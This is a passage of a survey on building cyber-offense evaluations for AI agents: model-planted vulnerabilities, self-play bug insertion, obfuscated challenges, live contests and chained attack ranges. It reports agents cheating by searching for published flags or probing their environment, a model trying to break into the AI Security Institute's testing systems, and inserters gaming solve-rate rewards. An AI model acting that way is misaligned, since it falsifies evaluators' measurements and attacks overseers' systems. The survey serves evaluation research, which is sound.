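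*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) applies the same approach to more realistic tasks. It describes a program that generates Linux environments in which an agent starts with an ordinary user account and must gain full control. The program leaves out scenarios from the 12-scenario test used afterwards, so that the agent isn't tested on scenarios it saw in training.

### Language models that plant vulnerabilities

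*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on vulnerabilities written by language models. Its system uses language models to plant flaws in real C and C++ projects, a task LAVA did with fixed rules. The system has two ways of choosing where to put the flaws.

The first method looks for code that the project's existing fuzzers can reach and prompts a model to weaken a safety check there with one small change. The second looks for functions similar to those with past CVEs, or has several specialist agents explore the project and propose flaws. An agent then makes the change, and the system traces how an attacker's input could reach it.

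A flaw counts as valid only if the altered project still passes its own tests and a proof input triggers the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. The first condition keeps the flaw hidden during normal use, and the second confirms that the flaw comes from the model's change.

Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 (6.4%) passed. The researchers also tested simpler versions of the second method to see which parts mattered:

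| Version of the second method | Altered project passed its tests | Flaw validated |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by one agent | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| With tracing of attacker input only | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| With repeated attempts only | 77.6% | 3.5% |
| Full system | 77.6% | 7.5% |

Two-thirds of the single-attempt flaws would have passed if the only check had been whether the software still worked, but none of them came with a valid proof. The most common failure in both methods was a proof input that never triggered the flaw. This can mean that the flaw is unreachable or that the model couldn't work out how to reach it. Discarding these cases may remove some of the hardest valid flaws, which bears on whether a model can build tasks beyond its own ability.

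To limit duplication, the first method caps the number of candidate sites in each file and rotates among types of flaw, while the second removes duplicate proposals. The second method's results are still far more varied, with 391 of the validated flaws spread across 62 categories of weakness, compared with 643 across 15 for the first. Most of the flaws are memory errors, but some are access-control flaws, the kind found on the parcel company's website.

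Lbath and colleagues also compared the generated flaws with real ones by looking at the functions each change touched. On a statistical measure of distance, the generated flaws were slightly closer to a set of real CVEs (0.165) than two sets of real CVEs were to each other (0.190). This suggests that the generated changes are about as localised as real ones. It doesn't show that they look natural to someone reading the code, and AutoCTF's players had complained that its flaws looked unnatural.

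The system runs without a human expert. The researchers used the flaws to train models to repair software, and the largest model's score on a repair test rose from 58.0% to 72.7%. Most of the flaws would still need exploits to serve as hacking challenges, since the proof inputs, like LAVA's, only trigger them.

### Whole applications written by models

A complete challenge also needs a service, a flag and a reference solution. There is very little public evidence on how well language models write all of these from scratch. Evaluators have published almost nothing about how many drafts fail, are near-duplicates or are rejected by human reviewers.

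Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* attributes OpenAI's and Anthropic's trust in the company to the human expertise that goes into each evaluation. Irregular also reports developing most of its challenges in-house so that models will not have memorised the solutions. These statements don't show whether models help write the challenges, or how much.

The closest published example is *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, March 2026), a study of software repair. It introduces EduCollab, a set of web applications that language models wrote in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Each application comes with functional tests and exploit tests, which are used together to check whether a repair has worked, much like CVE-Factory's two sets of tests.

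A generator of hacking challenges could reuse the same two tests, accepting an application if it works normally and the intended attack succeeds. But Cheng measured how well models repair these applications, so the study gives no solve rates for hacking agents.

Language models have also written networks for agents to attack. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026), a model writes the configuration file for a simulated network, a program checks that the file is valid, and agents try to compromise the network. As with Skandylas and Asplund's simulator, success in the simulation doesn't prove that real exploits would work.

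### The generate-and-check loop

The checks in these systems and earlier ones can be combined into a loop. Suppose a model has to turn the parcel company's website into a challenge:

1. The model drafts two versions of the site, one with the ownership check and one without it. It also writes functional tests and a reference solution.
2. A program builds both versions and runs the functional tests. Customers must be able to log in and read their own receipts, and the manager's receipt must contain the flag.
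3. The program runs the reference solution on the vulnerable version and submits the answer to the grader that players will use. It then changes the flag and repeats the run, because a script that simply prints a stored flag would pass the first time.
4. The program runs the same solution on the repaired version, where it must fail. The functional tests must still pass, since an attack also fails on a site that is down.
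5. The program tries trivial attacks, such as guessing common passwords, following every link and searching the player's files for the flag.
6. Agents attempt the challenge several times, and their successes give an estimated solve rate.

If a draft fails a check, the model receives the error and tries again, or the program discards the draft.

Cheng found that models' repairs were least trustworthy for whole applications and most trustworthy for single files. In the first step, it is therefore probably safer to write a correct website and then remove the check than to write a flawed one and ask a model to repair it. CyberForge avoids the problem this way by using the original project as its repaired version.

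The fifth step finds only the shortcuts that someone thought to try. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests telling an agent to cheat and giving it a budget, for example $10,000. If the agent can't break the test environment for that amount, evaluators treat the environment as secure enough. Spending this much on every challenge would cancel most of the savings from generating them, so the test makes more sense for infrastructure that many challenges share.

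The same paper recommends hiding random values, called canaries, in places where an honest solver has no reason to look. If an agent's output contains a canary, evaluators should not trust the agent's score. Letting agents attack the repaired version can also expose shortcuts.

Shortcuts also matter in training. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo's developers did not check how agents had obtained the flags in the recordings used for training. A model trained on such recordings could learn to look for shortcuts.

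The estimated solve rate in the last step is rough. An agent that fails all eight attempts could still have a true chance of success as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The estimate also depends on which agent makes the attempts. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* warns that a model may favour the kinds of vulnerability common in its training data, and that a similar model will share this bias. Using several different models to write and attempt the challenges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

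### Rewarding a generator by solve rate

A generator can also learn from the solve rate. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both inserter and solver. The inserter puts a bug into a real software project and weakens the project's tests to hide the bug, and the solver tries to repair the damage. Training improves both roles together.

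A program first checks that the bug is valid. Tests that passed on the original project must fail on the altered one, and some of the failing tests must pass once the inserter has weakened them. Every changed file must also contribute to the bug, so the program restores one file at a time and checks whether any failing test now passes.

The solver then makes eight attempts, and the fraction that succeed is the solve rate, s. If s is between 0 and 1, the inserter's reward is 1 − (1 + α)s. The researchers set α to 0.8, so each additional success costs the inserter 0.225 points:

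| Successes in eight | Calculation | Inserter's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fixed penalty | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 − 1.8 × 0.125 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 1 − 1.8 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 − 1.8 × 0.875 | −0.575 |
| 8 | fixed penalty | −0.8 |

The inserter receives −1 for an invalid bug. Its reward is highest for a bug that the solver repairs in only one of eight attempts, but aiming for that is risky. If the solver's true chance of success is one in eight, it will fail all eight attempts 34% of the time, and the inserter will receive the penalty.

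If p is the solver's true chance of success, the inserter's average reward is 1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸], where the last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. The average peaks at about 0.37 when p is about 0.26, so the inserter does best with bugs that the solver repairs in roughly a quarter of its attempts. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.

Self-play raised the model's scores on two tests of repairing real software by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points. But the solve-rate reward contributed very little to this, because the results were almost as good when the researchers rewarded the inserter for any valid bug. They think a single noisy number gives the inserter too little information about what made a bug hard.

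The instructions to the inserter had a clearer effect. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing in bugs made by undoing past changes to the project worked best.

An inserter could also hit the target solve rate without making useful tasks. Wei and colleagues give the example of a test that passes at random with the desired probability, so nothing the solver learns can help. The equivalent in a hacking challenge would be a service that releases the flag on a random fraction of visits.

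A less extreme inserter could keep adjusting one source of difficulty, for example by hiding the same type of bug more and more thoroughly. The solve rate would look ideal, but the tasks would cover only a narrow range of skills. The researchers recommend basing tasks on large and varied real projects and limiting how far training can move the inserter from its original instructions.

### Adding a frozen teacher

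The penalty for zero successes is the same whether a task is slightly too hard or hopeless. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by adding a teacher, a stronger model that does not change during training. In an initial experiment, the student, which is the model being trained, attempted each of 63 generated repair tasks four times. It always failed on 47 tasks, always succeeded on three and had mixed results on 13.

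The student's training method compares attempts at the same task, so the student learns nothing from a task when all attempts fail or all succeed. But the teacher solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts, and nine of them at least twice.

If the student never solves a task and the teacher succeeds in at least half its attempts, the student learns from the teacher's repairs and then tries again. Reinforcement learning then uses the tasks that the student now solves only sometimes and less often than the teacher. The inserter earns one point for each task that either stage can use, earns nothing for other valid tasks, and loses points for invalid ones. A solve-rate reward like that of Wei and colleagues would have penalised all 47 failed tasks, whereas this rule would reward the nine that the teacher solved at least twice.

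Three rounds of training raised the student's score on a test of real software repairs from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play reached 29.1% without a teacher, and 29.9% with the teacher's repairs but without the new rules for selecting and rewarding tasks. These differences are small, since scores typically varied by more than a percentage point between repeated evaluations.

Evaluators could use a stronger model in the same way to find out which unsolved challenges are solvable. For example, they could test it on the 384 challenges in CTF-Dojo that neither of its two models solved. This doesn't help when the model under test is the strongest available.

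Both self-play studies are about software repair, and neither tests whether its rewards would produce good hacking challenges. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it rewards a model for hiding a vulnerability only if a real exploit for it works, but its aim is to train code reviewers rather than hacking agents.

An inserted bug always comes with a repair, because undoing the change restores the original code. The same is true of an inserted vulnerability, but the repair doesn't show how an attacker could exploit it. A system that inserts vulnerabilities must therefore also produce a working exploit, or it could earn rewards for flaws that nobody can use.

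## 2026: altered challenges and live contests as answers to leaked solutions

Besides generating new challenges, evaluators can deal with leaked solutions in two ways that start from challenges people wrote. They can alter an old challenge while keeping its vulnerability, or test agents on new challenges during a live contest, before anyone publishes the solutions.

### How agents get flags without the intended skill

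A model may remember a flag from its training data. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested this by asking models for the flag of a reverse engineering challenge after giving them only its written description, without the program they would need to analyse. Claude Opus 4.7 still produced the full flag for two of 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%), and got at least four consecutive characters right for 25.9%. For 61 challenges from New York University's contest, no model produced a full flag, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%. Partial matches are weaker evidence of memory, because many flags are phrases about the challenge and a model could guess part of one.

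An agent with internet access can also look up the solution. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added a web search tool to an existing agent system and ran it on 180 of the New York University challenges. Its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published solutions, 63 in which the agent copied a flag and eight in which it followed someone's explanation. One agent installed the test set's software package, which contained the flag for every challenge. The researchers had told the agent to begin with a web search, so the results are better evidence that answers are easy to find than that agents prefer to look for them.

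In a separate experiment without the search tool, Lee and colleagues told agents not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop of 29%. If the attempts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The instruction may also have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge. The survey by He and colleagues also reports the 29% drop and the 71 cases. These figures come from different experiments, and the 71 cases involved web searches rather than memory.

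Finally, a fault in the test can give an agent credit it has not earned. CAISI examined its logs from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit disclosed vulnerabilities. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent passed by overloading the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

A challenge that is unsolvable by mistake can also lead an agent to attack the systems used to test it. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that staff had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but a generator that produces many unsolvable challenges could give agents many more reasons to try.

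### The Dreadnode audit

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the American security company Dreadnode measured how often agents take such routes. They ran 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench, giving every agent web search tools and up to 30 minutes per challenge.

Each model attempted every challenge once under each of three conditions. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard instructions told agents to solve the challenge legitimately, and the severe instructions listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

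This produced 1,518 traces, or records of what an agent did. The researchers excluded 23 of them because one model had mostly stopped without acting. A language model reviewed every trace, a program searched each one for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. An agent counted as cheating if it searched the web for the challenge's solution or probed its own test environment for the flag, but not if it only did general research on a technique.

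| Instruction | Flags obtained | Of these, with cheating | Without cheating | Clean solves as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 | 26.1% |
| Standard (21 models) | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 | 34.4% |

In the baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and models tried to cheat on a third of all tasks. "Cheating" is arguably a harsh word for this, since the agents had search tools and no rule against using them to find solutions. But even under the severe warning, eight models obtained at least one flag by cheating. With that warning, web searches fell from 161 cases to 25, while probing the environment rose from 15 to 20.

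Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some models' scores up to fivefold. GPT-5.4, for instance, captured 10 flags in the baseline, only 2 of them without cheating. But many agents that cheated could have solved the challenge anyway. Under the standard instruction, the number of challenges solved without cheating rose from 2 to 9 for GPT-5.4 and from 8 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

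Models obtained the flag in 41.5% of baseline attempts, and in 34.4% of attempts without cheating when given the severe warning. By this comparison, cheating added about seven percentage points to the average score. Discarding every baseline success that involved cheating would put the figure at 15 points, which is probably too high. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by four of the 23 challenges by chance, so results for individual models are rough.

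### Why CAISI found so much less

CAISI reported in 2025 that only 0.3% of its Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating. Dreadnode's 37.1% is higher partly because it is a share of successes, whereas CAISI's figure is a share of all attempts. Dreadnode's 78 cases make up 15.4% of all baseline attempts, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

The two teams also counted differently. CAISI counted only cases where cheating led directly to the solution, and calls its figure a lower bound. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, several language models scored each log, and a case counted only if their average confidence was at least five out of ten. Dreadnode counted any success in which the agent had searched for the challenge or its contest by name, even if the search had not helped.

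The models and their tools also differed. CAISI reviewed old logs collected for other purposes, many of them from weaker models. It found that only OpenAI's o3 (once) and GPT-5 (three times) had solved Cybench tasks with online solutions. CAISI describes those agents as reaching the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's agents had dedicated search tools. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common in CAISI's logs, and every model in one comparison tried to guess a flag at least once.

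Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already discourage cheating. Their results make this plausible, since only 2.2% of attempts under the severe warning both succeeded and involved cheating. But neither team applied its method to the other's logs, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

### Why evaluators don't simply block the internet

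Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up solutions, but the agent may still have learned them in training. It may also make the test less realistic. The AI Security Institute allows internet access in some tests because a capable human attacker would have it.

The institute instead reviews traces by hand before it publishes results. Asking the models can't replace this review, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Statistical methods for detecting contamination can't replace it either. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that these methods estimate how much memorization has inflated the score on a whole test, but can't determine whether an agent earned a particular flag.

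### Changing a program but keeping its flaw

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, used a tool called Evolve-CTF to rewrite Python challenges so that they look different but work the same way. If a model's success depends on familiar names or layout, its solve rate should fall.

Suppose the parcel company uses this program to price deliveries:

```python
def price(weight):
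    total = 4 + 2 * weight
    return total
```

Nothing checks that the weight is positive. A customer who enters −5 gets a price of −6, which means that the company would owe them money. An altered version might look like this:

```python
def velvet_router(kopje):
    # Sort the index before the cache expires
    for n in range(7 * 3 - 21):
        kopje = kopje + n
    lantern = 4 + 2 * kopje
    return lantern
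```

The names are new, the comment is irrelevant, and the loop never runs because 7 × 3 − 21 is zero. The pricing formula is unchanged and the check is still missing, so entering −5 still gives −6.

Evolve-CTF can make these changes:

- It replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with random ones, taken from programming vocabulary or a mixture of human languages.
- It inserts loops that never run, though it can take careful analysis to see this.
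- It inserts conditional statements that have no effect on the result.
- It inserts functions that the program doesn't need.
- It inserts comments, some of them plausible and others gibberish.
- It combines all four kinds of insertion, using fewer of each so that the program doesn't grow too long.
- It runs PyObfuscator, an existing tool that renames everything, encrypts the text inside the program and compresses the code.

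Used alone and in selected combinations, these changes turn each challenge into a family of 24 versions, including the original.

Evolve-CTF runs the challenge's reference solution to confirm that a version is still solvable. For the pricing program, that script would enter −5 and check that the price is −6. This test may be weaker evidence for some cryptography challenges, where the player receives an encrypted flag and the program that encrypted it. A script that uses only the encrypted flag would succeed even if an alteration had damaged the program. In those cases, the guarantee that the version is solvable depends on Evolve-CTF making only changes that can't affect what a program does.

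### Which challenges and models they used

Honarvar and colleagues began with 38 challenges that had Python-based solutions, 18 from Cybench and 20 from InterCode, which draws on picoCTF. They kept only those that four strong models of the time could solve reliably, because altering a challenge that models already fail would reveal little. Two Cybench challenges and 19 from InterCode qualified. The researchers then dropped five of the InterCode challenges, either because the files contained deliberate syntax errors that Evolve-CTF couldn't process or because the reference solution had a problem, which left 16 challenges in total.

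They tested nine models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3 Max, Kimi K2, MiniMax M2.1 and Magistral Medium 3. They also ran Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Kimi with reasoning set to high, making 13 configurations. The extra reasoning had little effect. Each configuration attempted every version five times. An attempt ended after three wrong flags or about 200,000 tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

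### What lowered the solve rate

The table gives the average solve rate for the main combinations. Each figure comes from 1,040 attempts.

| Code inserted | No other change | Names also changed | PyObfuscator also used, without the separate renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% |
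| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% |

New names and misleading comments made almost no difference. Combining the four insertions lowered the solve rate far more than any one alone, and PyObfuscator had the largest effect.

Even the lowest figures overstate the models' ability, because in three of the 16 challenges, running the supplied program reveals the flag, however unreadable its code is. If models always solved those three, they solved only about 12% of the other 13 when the code was obfuscated with PyObfuscator alone. Honarvar and colleagues recommend leaving such trivial challenges out of future tests.

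But the token limit, rather than the models' ability, may explain the failures on the altered programs. Almost 98% of failures came from running out of tokens and only 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags, so a larger allowance would probably have raised the solve rates. With all four insertions, agents used their tools about twice as often as on the originals, mostly to search for the relevant lines. After PyObfuscator, the successful agents typically noticed that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. In one failed attempt, a syntax error in such a script led the agent to waste most of its tokens on other ideas.

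Evolve-CTF can make saturated challenges distinguish between models again, but the added difficulty comes from reading cluttered code. Honarvar and colleagues say the challenge families don't test new security skills. The families are also a weak test for contamination because the alterations preserve each program's behaviour and therefore its flag. A memorised flag remains correct in every version, unlike in picoCTF's random variants. A published explanation of the exploit also still applies, though an agent may have to find the relevant code first.

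### Changing the description but not the program

Benkraouda and colleagues used a simpler method to alter reverse engineering challenges, renaming each one or rephrasing its description by hand while leaving the program unchanged. A model that analyses the program should do equally well on the original and altered versions, while a model that recognises the challenge by its name or wording may do worse on the altered one.

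They tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming. Each model attempted altered versions of challenges it had already solved. On picoCTF challenges, success fell by at most five percentage points. The falls were larger on the New York University challenges:

| Model | Challenge renamed | Description rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 points | 7.7 points |
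| Codex | 18.8 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 points | 25.0 points |

The researchers conclude that the models rely partly on surface cues but that most of their successes reflect real analysis. The second conclusion is safer. Every model started at 100% because the researchers had picked challenges it had solved once, and some of those successes would have been lucky. Success would therefore have fallen somewhat even on a second run of the unchanged originals, which the researchers don't report. The samples were also small. Codex's percentages fit a set of 16 challenges and GPT-5's a set of 20, so GPT-5's 30-point fall would be six challenges.

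The results from the two sources are also more consistent with luck than with memory as the reason models did worse on altered challenges. Models could recall some picoCTF flags but almost none from New York University's challenges, yet the alterations hurt their performance more on the New York University challenges. These are harder, so a model that solves one once is less likely to solve it again.

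*AgentLSD* (2026), a study of traps that mislead hacking agents, chose its pairs in a better way. The clean and trapped versions of each challenge have the same code, vulnerability and solution. The researchers first tested 11 clean web challenges and left out four that models solved only occasionally. They also generated new flags, and no one had published an explanation of these challenges.

### The case for live contests

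New challenges written by people avoid many of these problems. During a live contest, no solution exists for a model to remember or an agent to find, so evaluators can let agents use the internet. Experts can also include the unusual ideas that Burket and colleagues thought generators would struggle to produce. An altered challenge, by contrast, keeps an idea that players may already have explained in public.

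If any team solves a live challenge, that also shows it is solvable, and the number of teams that solve it gives some indication of its difficulty, although AI assistance now affects those results too. Lee and colleagues found, however, that 21 of the 210 archived challenges in the New York University set had missing files, missing container set-up or dead links, and they could not repair all of them.

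Live challenges also save evaluators the work of writing their own, because contest organisers already provide them. CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, listed 192 online events between January and August 2025. At least 45 of these used CTFd, the contest software that CTFusion works with.

### How CTFusion enters agents in a contest

Entering every agent in a live contest as a separate team would crowd the rankings, but if the agents shared an account, the contest website would mark a challenge as solved for all of them as soon as one solved it.

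CTFusion places a program between the agents and the contest website. The agents share one team account, but the program keeps a separate record of what each has solved. It sends the first correct flag for each challenge to the website and checks later submissions itself. It also downloads each challenge's files once, which reduces the load on the organisers' server. The human players still face one extra team, whose score combines the successes of all the agents.

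Lee and colleagues entered five contests in July and August 2025. They combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two agent systems, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. The six combinations solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the 180 older ones. The percentages imply that each combination solved between 9 and 17 of the 176 live challenges.

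Leaked solutions may explain some of this gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder. CTFtime gives each contest a weight based on participation, results and users' votes, which players treat as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the older ones. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two explanations. The three models ranked in the same order on the old and live challenges, so the old ones may still be useful for comparing models even if scores on them are too high.

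### What a live contest can't provide

The main weakness of live testing is that nobody can repeat it. Most of the five contests lasted 48 hours, too short for the number of runs needed to calculate reliable margins of error. A model released a week later has to take a different test, so a higher score could come from a better model or an easier contest. Developers also withdraw models, and Lee and colleagues had to leave the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their follow-up experiment on prior knowledge because it was no longer available.

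Evaluators can save a contest's challenges and reuse them later. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) converted contest challenges into a machine-readable set and ran four autonomous agents on it. But once players publish their solutions, the saved set has the same problems as any other archive.

Live contests can also become saturated. The low scores in CTFusion came from models that were already dated by the end of 2025. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the developers of the agent of the same name, reports that the agent captured 41 of 45 flags at Neurogrid, a 2025 contest for AI agents. New challenges prevent agents from relying on leaked solutions, but they may not be hard enough to separate the best models.

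## August 2026: chaining real vulnerabilities into multi-step attacks

CVE-Factory and similar systems rebuild vulnerabilities one at a time. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) joins rebuilt vulnerabilities into networks where an agent must compromise three machines one after another. The system produced RangeBench, a test set of 1,148 of these networks, known as cyber ranges. No expert chose which vulnerabilities to combine or designed the individual attack paths.

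### Why two exploitable machines may not form a chain

An agent that can exploit two machines separately may still be unable to attack one from the other. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of dependency.

A capability dependency is an ability that one compromise must give the attacker for the next to work. For example, a vulnerability that only lets an attacker read files on a machine can't support a later exploit that requires running commands there.

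A runtime dependency is a condition that must hold for an exploit to work from its new starting point. The compromised machine may lack a tool the exploit uses, or a firewall may block a connection the target has to make back to the attacker. Such problems can stay hidden while each vulnerability runs in its own isolated environment.

RangeFactory attacks the vulnerable software to find out what each vulnerability requires and provides, so nobody has to enter this information by hand, as people must for Skandylas and Asplund's generator.

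### How RangeFactory builds a range

The system works in five stages. All its AI agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

1. An agent attacks each vulnerability separately, with the help of published exploit material. An independent check confirms that the attack achieved a hidden objective, such as retrieving a planted marker. The agent then writes a guide to the attack that lists the tools and connections it needed.
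2. Another agent uses the access gained in this attack to find out what else an attacker could do. It might make the compromised machine contact a chosen address, which proves that an attacker can reach other machines from there. RangeFactory recognises six abilities: running commands, reading files, writing files, sending traffic from the machine's network, obtaining a credential and logging in with one. It relies only on abilities that a test has confirmed.
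3. RangeFactory turns public descriptions of company networks into templates, each with one empty slot per layer for a vulnerable machine. It fills the slots in the order of the attack and drops a combination as soon as one vulnerability can't supply what the next requires. It also checks the guides against the template's rules on which machines may communicate.
4. RangeFactory starts the network, and an agent uses the guides to carry out the whole attack. The agent has up to 300 turns and one hour, and must achieve a hidden objective on each machine in the right order.
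5. If the attack fails, another agent looks for the cause. When the attacking agent was at fault, it receives advice and tries again. When the vulnerabilities conflict, RangeFactory discards the range and records the conflict so that it can avoid the same combination later.

### A chain through the parcel company

Suppose the parcel company's network has three layers: a public website, a tracking service behind it, and a receipts database behind that. RangeFactory has two vulnerabilities to choose from for the website, and one each for the tracking service and the database.

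| Vulnerability | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Website, flaw A | A connection from the internet | Running commands on the website's machine |
| Website, flaw B | A connection from the internet | Reading files on the website's machine |
| Tracking service | Sending traffic from the website's machine | Running commands on the tracking machine |
| Receipts database | Sending traffic from the tracking machine, and a database password | Reading every receipt |

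Flaw A is compatible with the tracking service because an attacker who can run commands on the website's machine can also send traffic from it to the service. Flaw B is incompatible because it lets the attacker read files but not send traffic. RangeFactory can reject the pairing with Flaw B without starting either machine.

The last hop also needs a password. RangeFactory requires the template to put it on the tracking machine, in a file that the compromised account can read, because an attacker who can run commands there won't necessarily have the password otherwise.

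The chain from flaw A to the database now works in theory, but it could still fail. Suppose the tracking exploit makes the tracking machine connect back to the attacker's computer. If the guide mentions this connection, RangeFactory can compare it with the template's rules and reject the chain. But the agent may have left it out of the guide, since nothing blocked the connection when the tracking service ran alone. In that case, the conflict with the rules appears only when an agent runs the whole attack.

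### 1,148 ranges from 287 chains

Jiang and colleagues took vulnerabilities from CVE-Factory and Vulhub, a public collection of ready-made vulnerable systems. They kept those in software that ran as a network service, if a program could check the vulnerability's effects over the network.

| Stage | Started with | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking single vulnerabilities | 257 environments | 239 | 93.0% |
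| Matching them within templates | 23,789 proposals | 1,840 candidate ranges | 7.7% |
| Running the whole attack | 1,840 candidate ranges | 1,148 ranges | 62.4% |

The 1,148 ranges contain only 287 distinct chains. RangeFactory placed each chain in four networks that differ only in their background machines, which play no part in the attack. The smallest network has about seven visible machines and the largest about 50. An agent that can complete a chain in one network can also exploit every vulnerable machine in the other three.

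The totals also imply that every candidate chain either worked in all four networks or failed in all four. Some chains should have had mixed results, because the attacking agent often failed at first before succeeding on a retry. The researchers may have kept only chains that worked at every network size.

The chains use 213 of the 239 vulnerabilities, from 113 software products, and each of those vulnerabilities appears about four times on average. Many more chains are possible, since 239 vulnerabilities can form about 13.5 million ordered sets of three. In a test, 4% of randomly filled templates worked. At that rate, roughly half a million of the sets would form working chains, though they would all reuse the same 239 exploits.

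Starting a candidate range and attempting the attack once took an average of 16.2 minutes. The 1,840 candidates took 497 hours of machine time in total, or 26 minutes for each accepted range and about 1.7 hours for each distinct chain. These figures exclude retries. They also exclude the initial attacks on single vulnerabilities, which RangeFactory needs to perform only once.

### Why the whole attack has to run

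To find out which checks mattered, the researchers filled 200 sets of slots with each of four methods.

| Method of choosing vulnerabilities | Network started correctly | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By published descriptions of the CVE and service | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| By tested capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| By tested capabilities and known runtime requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

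That a network starts is weak evidence that anyone can attack it. Even with random choices, nearly nine in ten networks started correctly. The largest improvement came from using tested capabilities instead of published descriptions, which supports the decision to attack every vulnerability before combining it with others.

With the full method, 190 of the 200 candidate ranges passed the network checks, but only 120 of those had a successful attack. A generator that stopped after the network checks, as CTF-Forge did for single challenges, would have accepted 70 ranges that nobody had shown to be solvable.

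The attacking agent succeeded on 89 candidates at its first attempt. Of the 101 failures, RangeFactory attributed 77 to the agent and 24 to conflicts between vulnerabilities. With advice from the diagnosing agent, the attacking agent succeeded on 31 of the 77, but on only 14 when it was simply given 100 more turns. Without the record of conflicts, 21 of the 24 conflicts recurred in the next batch, compared with eight when RangeFactory could use the record.

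Most of the 70 rejected ranges may not have been broken. In 46 of them, the diagnosis was that the agent had failed, and RangeFactory had found no conflict in the chain.

### Checking what it accepted and rejected

Jiang and colleagues audited 150 of the accepted ranges. In 146 (97.3%), the vulnerabilities had the same effect as in their original environments. In 142 (94.7%), the recorded requirements and capabilities matched what happened during the attack. If the sample is representative, about 30 of the 1,148 ranges contain a vulnerability that no longer has its original effect.

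The audit did not look for shortcuts, such as the unplanned flaws that ExploitGym's agents often found in rebuilt software.

To estimate how many usable ranges RangeFactory had rejected, the researchers gave 150 of the 692 rejected candidates to Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the same guides and limits. It completed 12 (8%). At that rate, about 55 of the 692 would be usable. The true number could be higher, since Kimi-K3 may have failed on some ranges that a better agent could solve.

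RangeBench is therefore limited to attacks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete with instructions. Without them, the model completed only 36.2% of the same ranges, even though it was told which CVE affected each target. A generator can produce tests that are too hard for its own model by validating them with information that is withheld during testing.

### How far the agents got

The researchers tested Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Each model had one attempt at every range under each condition, with up to 300 turns and one hour. The table shows how many machines the models compromised when given the most information. The approximate figures follow from each model's average progress along the chains.

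| Model | First machine | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% |

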